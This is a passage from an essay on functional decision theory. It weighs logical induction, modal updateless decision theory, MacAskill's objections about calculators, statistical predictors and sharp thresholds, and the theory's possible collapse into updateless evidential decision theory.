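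### Probabilities and proofs about one's own choice

Researchers have made some progress on these problems. Logical induction, a method developed at MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, suppose that in a long series of pairs of statements, the second is true whenever the first is. A trader who noticed this could profit until the prices fit the pattern. The prices therefore come to reflect logical connections without anyone having to know every consequence of what she already believes.

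Demski thinks this substantially answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. But so far the agent can use the method only to work out what to expect if she learned that her function returns "both boxes". She wants to know what would be the case if it did. He says the result is closer in spirit to EDT and behaves more like FDT in some problems but not in general.

Another difficulty arises in a version of counterfactual mugging that uses the parity of a remote digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor wants to know what the agent would do if it were even. He can simulate her and tell her that it is even. She would have no way to check a coin toss, but she can calculate the digit in her head, so he would have to tamper with that calculation too. A comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes a 2023 draft by Martín Soto, who says that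 nobody has a principled way to tell which part of a computation corresponds to working out the digit. The commenter adds that Soto's own approach, which uses logical induction, risks fixing too much detail.

Modal updateless decision theory uses proofs instead of probabilities. It is named after modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which here describes what a formal system can prove.

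1. She ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best, she looks for an act for which she can prove "if I do this, I will get that outcome".
3. She performs the first such act she finds. If she finds none for any outcome, she performs some default act.

When she is offered a $5 bill and a $10 bill, she starts with the outcome of getting $10, proves that if she takes the $10 bill, she gets $10, and takes that bill. A spurious proof can't mislead her as it did in the five-and-ten problem, because she always performs the act her proof is about. This makes the "if" part of the proven sentence true, so she gets the outcome as long as her proof system proves only truths.

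An act counts as possible for this agent if she can't prove that she won't perform it. Demski considers this the most interesting evidence that FDT's talk of alternatives has real content. The agent is deterministic and will do only one thing, yet she has a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. But the theory is a toy model that works in worlds simple enough for modal logic to describe. In richer worlds, no program could always determine whether the proof she needs exists. Demski also finds it awkward to call the theory a version of FDT, because it doesn't use FDT's graphs.

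### Two calculators

Even with a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would have to know which things in the world compute her function. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't, so it displays –7336 for 6288 + 1048.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that its answers appear with the opposite sign. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that whether they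 run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets the displays. If he is right, whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem ran the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

He adds that most accounts of computation make the problem worse. Under these accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's, and there are usually many ways to match them. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

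A reader of the June 2026 post by Bentham's Bulldog answered with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of what it takes to implement a computation. On this account, separate parts of a physical system must correspond to separate parts of the computation's state, and the system's causal structure must match the computation's rules, even for states the system never enters. A process in the economy that happened to resemble the agent's function would therefore count only if it would also have responded as the function does to every other input. The reader concluded that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

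Stuart Armstrong made a similar point in his comments on MacAskill's essay. The agent may say "two-box" while her simulation says "deux boîtes", and they may weigh different amounts and run at different speeds, but none of these differences affects what the predictor puts in the box.

FDT may not even need the calculators to run the same algorithm. Anyone who sees 7336 on the first can infer that the second shows –7336, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, if an FDT agent had a twin with the same brain but a crossed wire that made the twin do the opposite of what she decided, the agent could take that into account. The agent needs a rule for inferring the other system's behaviour from her own output, and that rule can include a reversal.

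Bentham's Bulldog also raises a puzzle about an agent whose double is psychologically identical to her until they play the prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. If she cooperates, the two must have been running different algorithms, so she should have defected. If she defects, they were running the same one, so she should have cooperated. But identical agents will make the same choice unless chance plays a part, so if she follows FDT, her double does too and will cooperate. A double who defects must have followed some other procedure or made a random slip, and the agent's choice can't change which of these happened.

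These replies work for exact copies and exact translations of the agent's algorithm, but most predictors have neither. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing his own algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing the algorithm of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 would change its successor's, Claude Opus 4.7. Chalmers's account doesn't measure how similar two different algorithms are. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs such a measure and that nobody has a full theory of one. According to the commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, solving only the problem of impossible suppositions would give us just "Self-FDT", whose followers cooperate reliably only with copies identical down to the source code. Self-FDT would cover a perfect twin, but not the father in Procreation or a predictor with a page of notes.

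Demski replies that he needs facts about which computations are running anyway, since he thinks that whether an animal is suffering depends on them. MacAskill could reject that view of the mind. *FDT only applies to embedded agents* can't reject it as easily, because it relies on Omega knowing the agent's "code" and possibly simulating her. Both claims assume that there is a fact about what counts as her code and what counts as running it. Embeddedness therefore doesn't answer this objection, and the argument from embeddedness works only if the objection can be answered in some other way.

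### Predictors who don't model the agent

A predictor can be accurate without using anything that resembles the agent's algorithm. In MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or knows how the agent has behaved before, or has painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle not to pick it up. He thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. FDT would treat these correlations as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT.

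Many of FDT's defenders accept the conclusion. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and they say a blue-eyed FDT agent should take both boxes too. Armstrong says the same about predictions based on nationality, and Neal says it about statistical predictors in general. *FDT only applies to embedded agents* also favours taking both boxes against a model that has merely learned the patterns in a player's moves.

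This is less of a concession than it seems, because if the agent knows that she is English and that the predictor fills the box only for Scots, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. EDT therefore also recommends taking both boxes, as several commenters under MacAskill's essay pointed out. EDT and FDT give different advice only when she doesn't know which group she belongs to, for example because the predictor tests for a gene that she can't detect in herself. In that case FDT gives the same advice as CDT, and FDT's followers can't claim that it makes them richer.

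It is harder to say which reliable predictions depend on the agent's decision function. Levinstein and Soares also imagine that Death finds people by looking them up in an appointment book that reliably lists where they will be. Death knows nothing about how the agent thinks, yet they say that the entry depends on her decision function, since it is "Damascus" only because her function returns "stay". The eye-colour predictor is also very reliable, so the difference must be that the book would have had a different entry if she were going to decide differently, while her eyes would have been the same colour. Levinstein and Soares say that the agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities, but that a more general theory is needed.

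In a June 2026 paper, Sjölander proposes a way to measure part of this difference without supposing anything impossible. He asks how people would fare on average if a policy-maker could make everybody follow a given decision theory. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts "both boxes". Under CDT, everybody takes both boxes and gets x + z(1 − p) on average. Under EDT, if the predictor is accurate enough, everybody takes one box and gets z(1 − p) on average, but p may be lower. EDT does better if switching from CDT lowers p by more than x ÷ z, which is 0.1 percentage points with the usual sums.

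A predictor who relies on age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whichever theory people followed, so CDT does better. A predictor who also observes eye movements or brain activity might notice a change of theory, and then EDT could do better. On Sjölander's assumptions, any other theory that made everybody take one box would do as well as EDT. He doesn't assess FDT, but he says his variable for the agent's theory is similar in spirit to Levinstein and Soares's variable for the agent's algorithm. An experimenter could in principle estimate the effect by teaching different theories to randomly chosen groups, but the experiment would miss dependence without causation, such as that between calculators on opposite sides of the universe.

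Demski is more sympathetic to MacAskill here and suspects that FDT takes both boxes too often. He suggests that statistical regularities may have causes that involve reasoning. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they and the agent choose. If the agent imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should imagine those Scots deciding differently too. He thinks 10 per cent might be too few to change the forecast.

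Whether it is too few depends on the predictor's method. If the chance of a full box equals the proportion of Scots who take one box, a 10-percentage-point increase in that proportion adds $100,000 to the expected payoff, far more than the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, the same increase matters only when Scots are almost evenly divided.

Theories like FDT also handle badly some predictors who do reason about the agent. In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can think for much longer than the predictor. She works out the predictor's entire reasoning, learns the forecast, treats it as settled, and takes both boxes. A predictor who foresees this in outline leaves box B empty, so her greater intelligence costs her a million dollars. Demski says that toy versions of FDT fail in problems of this kind.

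Embeddedness doesn't help with statistical predictors. An embedded agent has a birthplace, a body and a past, all of which may be correlated with her choices, but none of which is a model of her reasoning. MacAskill's examples also count against the July argument's inference that if somebody can predict the agent, the predictor can know her code. Somebody who knows only that she is Scottish can predict her better than chance, and the author conceded that any accuracy better than chance would be enough.

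### Small changes that reverse the advice

Since FDT treats predictors and lesions differently, MacAskill argues that it must draw a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose a physical condition S both inclines people to take one box and directly causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent examines people for S and puts money in box B for those who have it. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend taking one box because there is now a predictor, and he finds this difference arbitrary. He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor, so that somewhere in the series a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

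The first of these arguments seems to rest on a mistake. A commenter who worked at MIRI and had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper replied that the agent's decision still doesn't affect S, whoever examines it. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in both versions. It also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor looks at eye colour, even though that predictor is an agent too.

Demski's reply to the gradual series is that every theory that maximises expected utility has thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the recommendation. If a coin decides which of two causal structures the agent will face, a slight change in the coin's bias can also change CDT's advice. The MIRI commenter compares this to choosing between two hotels as the price of the more expensive one slowly falls.

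The comparison works if the values of the options change gradually. A traveller who switches hotels when the prices cross loses almost nothing if she switches a little too early or too late. For FDT, let r be the agent's probability that the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on her function and is therefore 99 per cent accurate. If it does, taking one box is better by $979,000. If it doesn't, it is worse by $1,000. The expected advantage of one box is

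r × $979,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $980,000 − $1,000

which rises smoothly and passes zero when r is about 1 in 980. At that point the two options are worth the same, so the reversal is harmless.

But MacAskill could stipulate that the agent knows every physical detail of S, so that she has no uncertainty about the physical facts to smooth out the change. If a process either computes her function or doesn't, the advantage of taking one box could then jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 when a single part is added. Defenders can avoid this by saying that dependence comes in degrees, but then they need a measure of similarity, which nobody has. Demski's reply is therefore right about thresholds in general, but it would fully answer MacAskill only if somebody also solved the problem about algorithms.

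The July reply does not address this objection. If anything, embeddedness makes the objection slightly stronger. Demski and Garrabrant say that dualistic agents are made of different stuff from their environments, so Alexei's reasoning has a clear boundary. But Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as lesions and predictors, so one could turn into another by small steps.

### Replacing dependence with correlation

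All these difficulties come from distinguishing what depends on the agent's function from what is merely correlated with it. A defender could drop the distinction. The agent would then compare what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm returns "one box" with what she would expect if she learned that it returns "both boxes". She would no longer need impossible suppositions or a measure of similarity, and the values of her options would change gradually with her probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential version of this kind, and work on logical induction has so far led in the same direction.

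Bentham's Bulldog argues that this revision would turn FDT into updateless EDT, which recommends the act that would have made the agent expect the most utility if she had learned of it at the start of time. Suppose a gene correlates with taking both boxes, and the predictor checks only whether the agent has it. If she learned that her algorithm returns "one box", she would think it less likely that she had the gene and more likely that box B was full. The revised theory therefore tells her to take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. It also tells her not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, which is advice that FDT's supporters criticize EDT for giving.

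He considers avoiding this problem by counting only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. But somebody could add an algorithm that checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The revised theory would then again imply that she shouldn't smoke.

Murder Lesion, a case that Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, suggests a better answer. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot and always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends against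 it.

Levinstein and Soares point out that the lesion can't affect what the FDT function returns, because the agent's beliefs, values and graph mathematically determine the output. The lesion must therefore influence people without acting through the function. They suppose that it makes people more likely to have a built-in tendency to shoot, and that built-in tendencies override the function equally often in people with and without the lesion. Among those whom the function does control, one in five still has the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

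An agent who conditioned on the function's output would get the same answer. Learning what her own body will do tells her something about her lesion, but learning what a function returns on inputs she already knows does not, because it returns the same thing for everybody with those inputs. The advice that Bentham's Bulldog describes therefore follows from the revised theory only if "her algorithm" means whatever actually moves her hand. If it means a function she knows she is computing, the gene and the lesion don't affect the theory's advice, but a predictor who has modelled that function still does.

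This may explain an assumption that puzzled Schwarz, who couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares make their agent certain that she follows FDT. Without that certainty, her decision could be evidence about which function she has, and therefore about her genes. An AI system that could read its own program might come close to this certainty. People usually learn how they reason by observing themselves, so the collapse into updateless EDT is a more serious problem for FDT as advice for people.

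A defender could also accept that FDT collapses into updateless EDT, which avoids at least one of the objections to plain EDT. In XOR blackmail, let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs only t × $1,000,000. Updateless EDT therefore refuses, while plain EDT pays because it treats paying as evidence that the house has no termites. In Bomb, updateless EDT takes Left for the same reason as FDT, so the critics' objection about burning to death would still apply. FDT would no longer be a distinct theory, and it would lose its advice about genes and lesions in people who don't know how they reason.

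Embeddedness makes this collapse of FDT more likely. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues already follow EDT. An agent who knows that she is part of the world has good reason to expect correlations between her choices and other things in it, but she can't tell from this which correlations to ignore.
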